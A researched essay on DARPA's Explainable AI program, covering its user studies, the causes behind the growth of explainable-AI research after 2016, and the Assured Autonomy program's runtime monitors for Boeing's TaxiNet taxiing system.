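IHMC's team proposed that a good explanation satisfies the user and improves their "mental model", or understanding of how the system works. In their model, this better understanding helps the user do their task and gives them appropriate trust, so that they rely on the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Each step could fail. A person may like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or understand a system but still make poor decisions with it. The evaluators therefore planned to measure satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust separately.

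They also specified four conditions for the experiments. In the first, people use the new system without explanations. In the second, they get an explanation for every decision, and in the third, only part of each explanation. In the fourth, they use a leading system that was never designed to explain its decisions. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether explanations help at all, and the third helps to identify which component is responsible. The fourth is included because a team might build a weak system, show that explanations make it more useful, and overlook the fact that people would have done better with an ordinary one.

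Hoffman and colleagues wrote a short questionnaire to measure users' satisfaction with explanations. Its items covered, for example, whether an explanation had enough detail and was useful to the user's goals. They showed nine draft items to 35 people at a DARPA meeting, only three of whom described themselves as psychologists. Respondents mostly judged the items essential or useful, though many found one of them confusing.

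They then asked eight students and junior researchers to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and how cell phones find directions. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, which seems too strong. They had written the bad explanations themselves, with irrelevant details and some false statements. A questionnaire that can detect such flaws might still miss the difference between two plausible explanations of a neural network, which was the comparison the program needed.

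### Predicting a tank's next move

Oregon State University's team ran one of the program's most fully described experiments, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). The team recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course and excluded computer science majors. Each came to a laboratory for two hours and received $20. Participants watched an AI agent play a simple war game that the team had built. The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four areas of a map, and every turn it had to attack something in one of them. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points when friendly forces were damaged.

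At each of 14 decisions, participants saw the map and the state of every object on it. They chose the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. One group got no explanation, another saw "reward bars", a third saw "saliency maps" and the last saw both. These groups correspond roughly to the program's conditions of no explanation, partial explanation and full explanation. The experiment had no separate baseline system.

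The reward bars come from the way the agent made its choices. For each possible attack, it had learned to predict six kinds of future gain or loss, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or for damage to a friendly one. It added them up:

value of an attack = sum of its six predicted gains and losses

Suppose the agent predicts 30 points for damaging one enemy fort, 80 for destroying it and a loss of 15 from later damage to a friendly fort, with nothing in the other categories, for a total of 95. For a second enemy fort, it predicts 40, 80 and a loss of 45, for a total of 75, so it attacks the first. A participant who saw only the choice might guess that the agent always attacks the weakest target. The bars show that it chose the first fort because of the expected damage to friendly forts. Without those losses, the second fort would have scored 120 and the first 110.

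A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the output. To make one, the software altered an object, for example by changing its health by 30% or turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the predictions changed. Brighter colors marked larger effects. But such a map shows only where a model is sensitive. Rudin gives an image for which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

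After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their answers against its actual method. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. Reward bars seemed to contribute more than saliency maps, whose separate effect was not statistically significant. One subtle flaw was that the agent gave too much weight to the risk of harming its own side, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. All eight participants who noticed this flaw had seen the reward bars.

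Participants' predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. When the agent did something counterintuitive, every group could score below the 25% expected from guessing. At one point, 77% of participants expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friend, but it attacked another enemy. On four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the participants who saw no explanation were right, so an explanation could add little.

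More explanation could even make predictions worse. On three decisions, people who saw both kinds of explanation predicted worst and those who saw none predicted best. People who saw both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. They gave the best accounts of how the agent worked but could not reliably predict what it would do next, which matters more to someone deciding whether to let it act alone.

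Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, concluded that no explanation format was clearly best. They suspected that the agent was part of the problem, because it had learned which actions worked without learning to predict how the game would unfold, and so had no coherent prediction to explain. They built a second agent that planned ahead, using the commercial game StarCraft II, and tested two sets of explanations with 11 people each. Participants who could see the agent's plans made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss its reasoning, compared with 20 in the other group. The study was small, and the number of comments doesn't show whether participants judged the agent's reasoning correctly.

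The Oregon State team next gave people a procedure to follow as well as an explanation. The US Army has used after-action reviews since the 1970s to go over what should have happened in an exercise, what did happen and why. The team adapted these questions for AI and asked people to predict each decision before they saw it. In a controlled comparison, people who followed the procedure found more of the agent's reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms than people who had the same explanations without it. Van Lent's group had also built its "Explainable AI" around an after-action review in 2004.

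### 12,700 participants

Turek counts about 12,700 participants in user studies across the program. About 10,800 took part without supervision, often through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

Turek's main finding is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions. This is weak evidence that the explanations are any good, since people may like explanations that don't help them. The other findings are more informative. Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them. They help more when the AI is wrong and in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them can make people perform worse. Oregon State's easy decisions and overloaded participants fit this pattern. However, Turek gives no effect sizes, and the one report cited for these findings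 covers only the first phase, so it is hard to know how large or consistent the effects were.

A team at Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on software that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. It explained each decision by showing a few past images, chosen using a mathematical theory of teaching. Radiologists could then predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This was a success as a test of the radiologists' mental model of the software, and a doctor who can anticipate the software's mistakes may know when to overrule it. But the result does not show that patients got better diagnoses.

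Berkeley's team let people give written rules to a self-driving car, and Turek reports that this made the car safer and raised users' trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. The program's stated goal was appropriate trust, though, so higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers collaborated with IARPA's trojan detection program on a tool to help people spot classifiers that someone had secretly tampered with. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time working alone.

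### What later researchers kept

Some of the program's methods are still in use. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) measured users' reactions with an eight-item Explanation Satisfaction Scale, almost certainly the IHMC questionnaire without its confusing item, and measured trust separately. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) reused Oregon State's tank data to study how best to score people's predictions. These two examples don't show how common the methods are, and most papers on explainable AI seem to involve no human test.

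The largest count comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and searched the titles and abstracts for signs of human testing. The search left 253 papers, of which 16 were off topic. They read the other 237 and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the original total. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

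The true figure is probably well above 0.7%. To pass the filter, an abstract needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview", and "study" was not on the list. Anderson and colleagues call their tank experiment "a user study", so a paper with an abstract like theirs would have been counted as having no human test. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a smaller review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included tests of explanations on users. One in five is the more believable estimate for work at that level.

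Even that may be an improvement. In 2017, the year the program started, Miller and colleagues reviewed 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI and found that none included any test with people. The two reviews cover different kinds of papers, so they cannot show a trend, let alone that DARPA caused one.

One likely reason the habit didn't spread further is that experiments with people take time and money. A speech team could score a new version of its system within an hour, using free software and a stored transcript. Oregon State's experiment, which compared four versions of one interface, needed approval from two ethics committees, about 250 hours of participants' time and nearly $2,500 in payments. When the team built a new agent, it had to recruit new participants.

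Researchers who run human tests often skip the precautions that the program recommended. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) urged AI researchers to report their experiments as psychologists do, describing the participants, instructions, tasks and control conditions. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 omitted the number of participants. Others relied on two or three experts, or on college students in place of pilots and doctors. Many only asked people whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one. The program's four conditions called for a tougher comparison, with giving no explanation.

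Better experiments have not settled whether explanations help. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* considers decisions that have a right answer, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Most studies of such decisions show people which features of the case influenced the AI. The evidence remains inconclusive on whether seeing these features makes people more accurate or less likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

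## Why explainable AI research grew after 2016: DARPA among competing causes

Searches for research on explaining AI systems find a handful of papers from 2014 and thousands from 2024. The growth began around the time DARPA announced its Explainable AI program, and many later papers connect the two. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), for example, states that the program "spurred a surge in research" on the subject. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead attributes much of the growth to European data protection law. Researchers also had more reason to seek explanations after 2012, as neural networks spread, and from 2016 they had free software for producing them. These causes overlap in time, so dates alone can't separate them, but each should have left other evidence, such as particular kinds of papers, funders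 or authors.

### Counting the papers

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. Jacovi searched titles and abstracts for about twenty terms, including "interpretability", "saliency" and "feature importance", kept papers that matched at least two, and added others from reading lists and citations. The collection includes papers that don't use the term "explainable AI", so changes in vocabulary distort its count less than most others. The number of papers generally rose from year to year, mainly because of computer science. In other subjects, the biggest jumps came in 2016, 2018 and 2021.

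A larger study from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, analyzed more than 16,000 publications (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025, *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*). It found that terms such as "explainable AI" suddenly became more common from 2016 and gradually replaced "interpretability", the usual word until then.

The term "explainable artificial intelligence" overtook "interpretable machine learning" but may not have supplanted it, since use of the older term also grew. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for exact phrases. They found "explainable artificial intelligence" in one paper a year from 2004 to 2006, when van Lent's group was using the term for its Army training game. The next two papers appeared in 2017, followed by 22 in 2018 and 1,963 in 2024. The older vocabulary was still ahead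 in 2018, with 33 papers on interpretable AI or interpretable machine learning. "Interpretable machine learning" alone rose from 4 papers in 2014 to 960 in 2024.

Growth at the leading conferences was less steep. Nauta and colleagues' review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), includes 5 papers from 2014, 3 from 2015 and steadily more from 2016, but the overall rise was not exponential. To explain the low early numbers, Nauta and colleagues suggest that researchers may have been less interested in the topic or may not yet have used the review's search terms.

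### Growth or relabelling?

An example with invented figures shows how to separate growth in the research from growth in the use of its label. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on explaining AI in one year, and 10 of them carry the label "explainable AI". Some years later they publish 1,000, and 700 of them carry it.

labelled papers = all papers on the topic × share that carry the label

The research has grown tenfold, from 100 papers to 1,000, and the share carrying the label has risen from 10% to 70%. A search for the label alone would therefore show a 70-fold increase, from 10 papers to 700. Papers without the label have also increased, from 90 to 300. If the labelled share had stayed at 10%, there would now be 100 labelled papers, so the change in vocabulary accounts for the other 600. DARPA might have caused that entire change without contributing to the 900 extra papers, which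 need a separate explanation.

The Web of Science figures follow this pattern. From 2018 to 2024, papers using DARPA's term increased about 90-fold and papers using the older terms increased at least 29-fold. Renaming cannot explain much of this growth, because there were too few older papers to rename. Rudin pointed out that some earlier work used neither name. Jacovi's broader search should have caught much of that work, and it still shows growth.

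So the growth was real, but some of it reflects the growth of AI research as a whole, since none of these counts is a share of all AI papers. The rest must have a cause that increased research under both names. DARPA's promotion of the word "explainable" could have raised interest in the whole subject, but so could anything else that made people worry about models they didn't understand.

### Models that nobody can read

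The most obvious cause other than DARPA is deep learning. In *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning algorithms*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) argue that it made AI systems harder to explain than systems built on hand-written rules. If this difficulty drew researchers to the subject, methods for looking inside networks should have appeared soon after networks began winning image recognition contests in 2012, without prompting from DARPA.

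Jacovi lists the ten computer science papers that explainable AI researchers in that discipline cite most. Four of them were public before Gunning met prospective bidders for DARPA's explainable AI program in August 2016. Two, from 2013 and 2014, show how to visualize what an image network responds to. A third, from 2015, traces a network's answer back to individual pixels. The fourth, published in February 2016, introduces a method called LIME.

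Kowalska and Kwaśnicka associate the growth with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but this seems to explain only part of it. *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) maps 3,488 journal articles with "explainable AI" or a variant in the title, grouping them once by the works they cite and again by their keywords. The keyword group on language processing and large language models contains 218 articles, or 6%. Image networks are more prominent, and so are "tree ensembles", which combine the answers of many decision trees, sometimes hundreds, and are therefore much harder for a person to read than a single tree. The broader cause is therefore the spread of opaque models of all kinds, of which neural networks are the best known.

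This accounts for the demand for explanations better than it accounts for when the research grew. Neural networks were winning contests four years before the growth began, although other professions may have taken that long to start using them.

### What followed DARPA's announcement

If DARPA revived the name "explainable AI", papers should begin to use it soon after August 2016, and they do. Aria and colleagues searched for titles containing the name from 2015 onward and found none before 2017. In October 2017, *Grad-CAM++*, which presents a method for explaining image networks, listed both "Explainable AI" and "Interpretable ML" as index terms. A paper could carry both labels, which is another reason use of the older term kept growing.

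The dates fit less well with the claim that DARPA caused the growth itself. Jacovi found a jump outside computer science in 2016. DARPA's teams didn't start work until May 2017, and news of the program came too late to inspire many papers in 2016. Even if the program launched in 2015, as Berkouk and colleagues say, outside researchers could hardly have responded before they heard about it.

After the program ended, the number of papers using the label in the Web of Science more than doubled, from 934 in 2022 to 1,963 in 2024. This is strong evidence that the field did not depend on the program's contracts. It doesn't rule out that DARPA helped start the field, which could then have kept growing without it.

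Papers that credit DARPA with the growth tend to cite other papers instead of data. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeats the view of a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada that the term became popular after DARPA published a paper about it. For the DARPA paper, it cites Gunning and Aha, which appeared in 2019, a year after the survey. Adadi and Berrada may well have meant earlier DARPA documents, but the error shows that surveys can repeat a plausible claim without checking it.

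The French researchers have become more cautious in describing the link. Their 2024 conference abstract, *The field of explainable AI*, said that a "sudden appearance" of publications followed the program. A year later, they wrote that the change in vocabulary "largely coincides" with the program. The later wording makes no claim about causes and is easier to defend.

### A right to explanation

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and the law took effect in May 2018. It restricts automated decisions about people and entitles them to useful information about the logic behind such decisions. Lawyers soon disagreed about whether this amounted to a "right to explanation". The GDPR's dates fit the growth in explainable AI research about as well as the dates of DARPA's program do.

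Berkouk and colleagues examined the motives stated in the most-cited papers and found authors naming the GDPR as a major one as early as 2017. However, authors need to show that their work matters, and a new law is a convenient reason to give. A scientist who had already built an explanation method could add the GDPR to the introduction without changing anything else.

The topics of the papers offer a better test. The law covers decisions about people, so it gives nobody a reason to explain a model that predicts the strength of concrete. Yet Aria and colleagues found articles on concrete mixtures, diseased plant leaves, landslides and the inspection of eggs with infrared light. Their keyword group on remote sensing and maps has 183 articles, and the one on climate and energy has 159. The law might affect research on fraud detection, but the two groups that deal with it are smaller, with 124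 and 106 articles. The law may have encouraged some of this research, but it cannot account for such a wide range of topics.

Citation counts can't be used to judge the law's influence on explainable AI research until someone sorts the papers by hand. The percentages in Jacovi's list of the law papers that computer scientists cited imply a total of only about 54 citations, which would suggest that hardly any computer scientists were reading legal scholarship. But the automatic classification in the database behind the list put a well-known paper on the GDPR and the "right to explanation" under mathematics, and another, "The Right to Explanation, Explained", under economics.

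### Free software that works on any model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", a form of what DARPA called model induction that explains one prediction at a time. LIME varies the input, for example by deleting words from a message or hiding patches of a picture, and fits a simple model to the original model's outputs. It gives more weight to altered copies that resemble the original input, and reports the few words or patches that most affected the prediction. It needs no access to the model's internals, so people can use it on a neural network, a tree ensemble or a commercial product.

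LIME's developers demonstrated it on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 suspected that it was relying on the snow. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The test was small and the flaw unusually easy to see, but the results showed why someone might want the tool.

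SHAP followed in May 2017, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It divides credit for a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The paper illustrates the problem with three men who earn money according to the best score any of them gets on a set of questions. They answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so together they earn $5. Each man's Shapley value is the amount he adds when he joins the team, averaged over all possible joining orders. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins before the first, he adds $4 and the first adds $1. The third man never adds anything. Their shares are therefore $3, $2 and $0.

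SHAP treats the inputs as the men and the prediction as the money. When a model only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the inputs are independent of one another, the answer is simple:

credit for an input = its weight × (its value − its average value)

Other models need more computation, and the paper describes several shortcuts for them. The developers also asked ordinary people to divide the credit in the men's story and in a similar one about symptoms. The participants' answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of LIME or an older method.

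If free tools drove the growth, many papers should apply existing methods to new subjects rather than invent new ones, and papers in unrelated subjects should cite the same few tools. The map by Aria and colleagues roughly fits this pattern. One group of articles relies on LIME and SHAP, another on Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network, and a third on tree ensembles. The Grad-CAM group includes papers on brain tumors and plant diseases, and the tree group includes papers on maps and financial fraud. Two articles that cited the same works were hardly more likely to share keywords than two chosen at random (correlation 0.04). Papers on the concepts behind explainability, by contrast, mostly stayed within their own topic. LIME and SHAP were also the two most-cited works in Jacovi's list.

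Of the possible causes of the later growth, the availability of easy-to-use tools such as SHAP has the best evidence. A scientist who studies landslides can add a SHAP chart to a paper with software that runs in an afternoon, without a DARPA contract or a legal duty to explain the model. But these tools were a response to opaque models, and nobody would have used them without some demand for explanations.

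### Demand from doctors and banks

Much of that demand came from medicine, which Berkouk and colleagues rank second to computer science in number of papers on explainable AI. Jacovi found that the medical literature grew exponentially, with especially large jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Aria and colleagues' map groups 190 articles under brain tumors and magnetic resonance imaging and 108 under COVID-19, which may have contributed to the 2021 jump.

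Doctors had already refused to accept Mycin's diagnoses without reasons in the 1970s, so demand for explanations alone can't explain why research grew rapidly forty years later. By then, models could do useful work on medical images and records, and software could produce some sort of explanation for them. Medical researchers had also begun to respond to that demand before DARPA did. LIME's developers cite several earlier papers that proposed interpretable models for medicine, including 2015 work on predicting strokes that Rudin contributed to.

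There is less evidence for finance. Banks have to justify decisions about loans and suspected fraud, and their interest appears in Aria and colleagues' two groups of articles on fraud detection. But those groups also cover other subjects, and together they contain 230 articles, compared with 298 in the two medical groups. Banks may also never publish the work they do on their own models in journals.

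### Who paid for the best-known papers

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, credits DARPA's 2016 program with turning explainable AI into a formal research enterprise "by funding post-hoc techniques like LIME and Grad-CAM". If that were true, DARPA would deserve credit for these techniques as well as for the field's name.

LIME was public before DARPA's explainable AI program existed. The LIME paper's acknowledgements list two awards from the Office of Naval Research and partial support from TerraSwarm, a research center set up in 2013. According to the TerraSwarm Research Center's *LIME, new and better machine-based malware analysis tool* (2017), the center worked on networks of smart sensors, and LIME co-developer Carlos Guestrin was one of its investigators. TerraSwarm was part of STARnet, a semiconductor research program co-sponsored by DARPA and an industry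 body. So some DARPA money helped pay for LIME, but it didn't come from a program on explainable AI.

*Grad-CAM* appeared in October 2016, seven months before DARPA's teams began work, so the program cannot have paid for the invention, though it may have supported later improvements. SHAP's acknowledgements list the National Science Foundation, the American Cancer Society and the National Institutes of Health.

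The field's most-cited survey is by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), who classify explanation methods and connect them to "responsible AI". They thank the Basque and Spanish governments, the European Union and the foundation of the Spanish bank BBVA. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists German and Korean funders. Explainable AI clearly attracted researchers who had no money from DARPA's program.

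Some influential work came from the program. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) acknowledges both the program and the NSF by name. The program also funded the literature review that Mueller and colleagues wrote for it, but their acknowledgements name only the Air Force Research Laboratory, which managed the agreement. A search for "DARPA" in acknowledgements would therefore miss this review. It would also count LIME, which the program did not fund.

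Acknowledgements show that DARPA's program did not fund the two tools that most later researchers cite, and that many people outside the program had found other support by 2019. But we can't tell from them whether a paper would have been written without its funding.

### Who joined, and what they wrote

The French team also found that nearly 60% of the 100 most-cited authors in explainable AI had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI as a whole, only 10 appeared in the team's collection, and only one had co-written any of the 100 most-cited papers on explainable AI.

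Someone who had never published on deep learning could still have spent years on explanation, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that DARPA, or something else, drew newcomers to the subject. Researchers like Rudin had studied interpretability without neural networks, using simple models that people could read. The figure would be more useful if it separated such researchers from people who came from other subjects.

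Lists of the most-cited authors can also depend on very few papers. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, ranked authors in a smaller sample of 1,521 papers. Five authors near the top each had only two papers and 8,437 citations, 8,402 of which came from the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. If the French list has the same problem, a few surveys with many authors could change the 60% figure a lot.

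Berkouk and colleagues found that literature reviews make up at least five times as large a share of papers in explainable AI as in comparable computer science topics. Four of the ten most-cited papers in Shrinivasa and colleagues' list are clearly surveys. The reviews propose competing ways to classify the methods, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* surveys the other surveys. So part of the growth in papers comes from researchers trying to organize existing work.

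Researchers keep trying partly because they don't agree on the basic terms. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) counted words beginning with "explain", "interpret" and "compreh" in papers from several research communities, such as computer vision and language processing, and found that the communities approached the idea differently. In 2026 *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* still criticized researchers for pursuing incompatible goals under one name.

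Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation. Berkouk and colleagues cite a proof that some popular methods can, in some cases, do no better than chance at revealing what influences a model. They found little sign that such results had changed what researchers do. DARPA's Explainable AI program did not establish a shared measure comparable to word error rate in speech recognition, and nobody else has persuaded the field to adopt one.

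### Does the field protect AI from criticism?

Berkouk and colleagues propose a sociological explanation. They call explainable AI a "frontier space" between the people who build AI models and the public. Regulators, journalists and users demand that AI be understandable, and researchers in this space respond with explanation methods, while the core of AI research continues "sheltered from the most direct controversies". Because the field answers to so many outsiders, its researchers keep producing new methods for new demands and never agree on foundations. Berkouk and colleagues stress that nobody planned this, and they present their explanation as a hypothesis that still needs confirmation.

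It does fit several of their findings. Few of AI's leading authors work in the field, reviews help outsiders understand it, and new methods keep appearing while none are discarded. An earlier abstract, *Heterogeneity without controversy* (2024), went further and argued that the research serves mainly to "fuel market strategies" and meet institutions' demand for explanations, and that it does so with almost no controversy.

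Other explanations also fit these facts. Few researchers reach the top of two specialties, so a low overlap with AI's most-cited authors might appear in any field close to AI, and the French team gives no comparable figure for a neighboring field. The lack of an agreed metric may reflect the difficulty of the problem, since a doctor, a programmer and a rejected borrower need different things from an explanation.

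The claim that controversy is almost absent is hard to accept. In the title of her paper, Rudin tells researchers to stop explaining black box models for important decisions, and that paper is second in Shrinivasa and colleagues' list, with 8,270 citations. But people can cite an objection thousands of times without acting on it, which may be closer to what the French team means.

Their own comparison with fairness research also raises a problem. Fairness research grew amid public criticism of AI too, yet they say that mathematical impossibility results shaped how researchers approach its questions. Outside pressure therefore does not always prevent a field from finding common foundations, and something about explanation itself must be part of the reason explainable AI has not found them.

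The hypothesis makes a stronger prediction that nobody seems to have tested. If explanations protect AI developers, then regulators, customers or courts should object less to a system once it comes with a LIME or SHAP chart, whether or not the chart is accurate. Researchers could test this with records of procurement decisions or complaints. Without such records, the French study has good evidence that the field is divided and attracts many outsiders, but much weaker evidence about how this affects the rest of AI.

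If the field exists mainly to satisfy outside demands, as the hypothesis holds, DARPA was only one of the institutions making them, and an early one. European regulators and hospitals soon asked for explanations for their own reasons, and probably would have done so without DARPA.

### How much of this to credit to DARPA

DARPA deserves most of the credit for the name. "Explainable artificial intelligence" had almost disappeared from the Web of Science for ten years when the agency took it up, and it returned within months of the announcement. None of the other causes would have favored that particular phrase, though the GDPR debate over a "right to explanation" might have encouraged the use of "explainable". LIME's name contains "interpretable", and "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" introduced SHAP.

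DARPA's share of the growth was probably much smaller. Researchers were already writing about opaque models by 2016, use of the older vocabulary kept growing too, and the explanation tools that medicine and engineering adopted came from outside the program. DARPA may have brought the growth forward by a year or two by paying a dozen teams and showing other funders that the topic was respectable. That effect would be hard to detect in counts that were rising quickly anyway, so the evidence can't rule out a larger one.

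Better data could narrow down how much of the growth was due to DARPA. The program's agreements are numbered, and the 2018 survey and Mueller and colleagues' report both include their numbers. Someone with the full list could search for those numbers in the acknowledgements of papers in a collection like Jacovi's, then check how many later authors had trained or published with a funded team. Monthly counts of papers from 2014 to 2018, sorted by topic rather than wording, would show whether growth sped up after August 2016 or was already under way. The names of the teams that bid for the program and narrowly lost would be the most useful data, because someone could compare their later papers on explanation with the winners'.

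## Assured Autonomy: the program and the spread of its label

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program looked for evidence that a self-directing vehicle is safe, even when some of its parts have learned their behavior from data. DARPA announced the program in August 2017, three months after the Explainable AI teams began work, and scheduled it to run from 2018 to 2022. A later briefing credited it with establishing a research community, and a university institute and a national workshop have since used its name.

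### Safety arguments and learned components

To argue that an aircraft or a car is safe, engineers traditionally follow strict design standards and then test the finished system. DARPA (2017) pointed out when announcing the program that this approach assumes the system does not learn or change once it is in use. If a car's braking software keeps learning on the road, the version in use next year won't be the one that passed the tests.

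A learned component can also fail even if it never changes after training. For example, a neural network may fail on a runway that looks unlike its training images. The program's best-documented experiments dealt with this second problem, so they offer little evidence about systems that continue to learn.

Another approach is to operate the vehicle long enough to measure its accident rate, then compare that rate with human operators'. In *Assured Autonomy*, program manager Sandeep Neema (2017) cited a RAND Corporation estimate that such testing could take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare and serious accidents.

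DARPA's alternative was "continual assurance". The program's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines this as provisionally assuring at design time that a system is safe and works correctly, then having people or software monitor, update and evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its surroundings change. It also defines a "learning-enabled component" as one whose behavior depends on knowledge it acquires and updates through learning.

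### Conditional evidence, monitors and guards

Safety engineers often set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence, such as test results, for each claim. For learned components, Neema proposed "conditional evidence", which holds only under stated conditions. For example, tests might show that a network finds the centerline of a dry runway in daylight. Those results support claims only about dry runways in daylight, so an onboard system has to check that both conditions still hold.

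The program divided the work into four technical areas:

1. Design-time teams used models, simulation and formal verification, which means mathematical proof about a design, to produce the conditional evidence.
2. Other teams built monitors, which check in operation whether the conditions still hold, and guards, which restrict the system or take over when they don't. A monitor might compare the camera's images with those used in training.
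3. A third group worked on the "dynamic assurance case", software that recalculates how well the evidence supports each claim while the vehicle is running.
4. Companies and military laboratories supplied vehicles for experiments. An organization that supplied a vehicle could not win a contract in the other three areas.

Neema's slides gave sample targets for the final phase. Teams would handle systems with 100 dimensions and four to six learned components, and monitoring would use at most 10% of the system's computing resources. The assurance case would draw on 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence, and the number of physical trials would fall by a factor of 1,000, from between 10,000 and 100,000. But DARPA labeled these figures as illustrations and asked each bidder to propose metrics for its own methods, so outsiders had no common score to compete for, as in the Explainable AI program.

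### Keeping an aircraft on the centerline

Boeing's TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the ground. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its heading is off, and a hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for conditions in which TaxiNet failed. Boeing gave the team at Berkeley a version of the network without revealing its training images. Software set up more than 4,000 runs in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position. The aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline and had to get within 1.5 meters of it in 10 seconds, then stay there until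 the 30-second run ended. It succeeded in 55% of the runs and left the runway in 9%.

The team then traced the causes. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and at a point where an intersecting runway hid the markings. Its performance was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the image after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. When they reran the failures with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

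Retraining on a wider range of images raised the success rate to 82%. The best version, trained on extra images from the two hardest stretches of runway, reached 86% and left the runway in only 0.5% of runs, though it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, but noted that Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype. The original network worked well in the late morning, so a claim limited to those hours and to runways without intersections would have had much better support, as conditional evidence is meant to provide.

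Such a claim is useful only if the aircraft can detect when the claim's conditions no longer hold. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a monitor built for a taxiing system of the same design, almost certainly also Boeing's, with a limit of 2 meters. The monitor combines the network's estimates, the camera image and the aircraft's recent positions, and checks whether the image is unfamiliar. It then calculates the probability that the aircraft is actually within the limit, now and over the next two seconds. In one example this probability was about 95%. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The system converts these probabilities into commands to continue, slow down or stop.

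In three test conditions where the network did fairly well, the monitor scored perfectly. Its advantage over the network was greatest where the network did worst. Under overcast skies at midday, a network trained only in clear weather recognized just 1% of cases where the aircraft was more than 2 meters off. The monitor recognized 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the safe cases. An airline might not accept an aircraft that stops so often without cause, though a false alarm on the ground does less harm than a missed deviation. The tests took place in simulation, and Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that they were not exhaustive.

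The dynamic assurance case was less developed. The monitor's probability, which changed from moment to moment, corresponds to one claim in the case. Asaadi and colleagues left updating the wider case with such probabilities to future work. They thought people should revise the written argument between missions, since its main purpose is to convince people.

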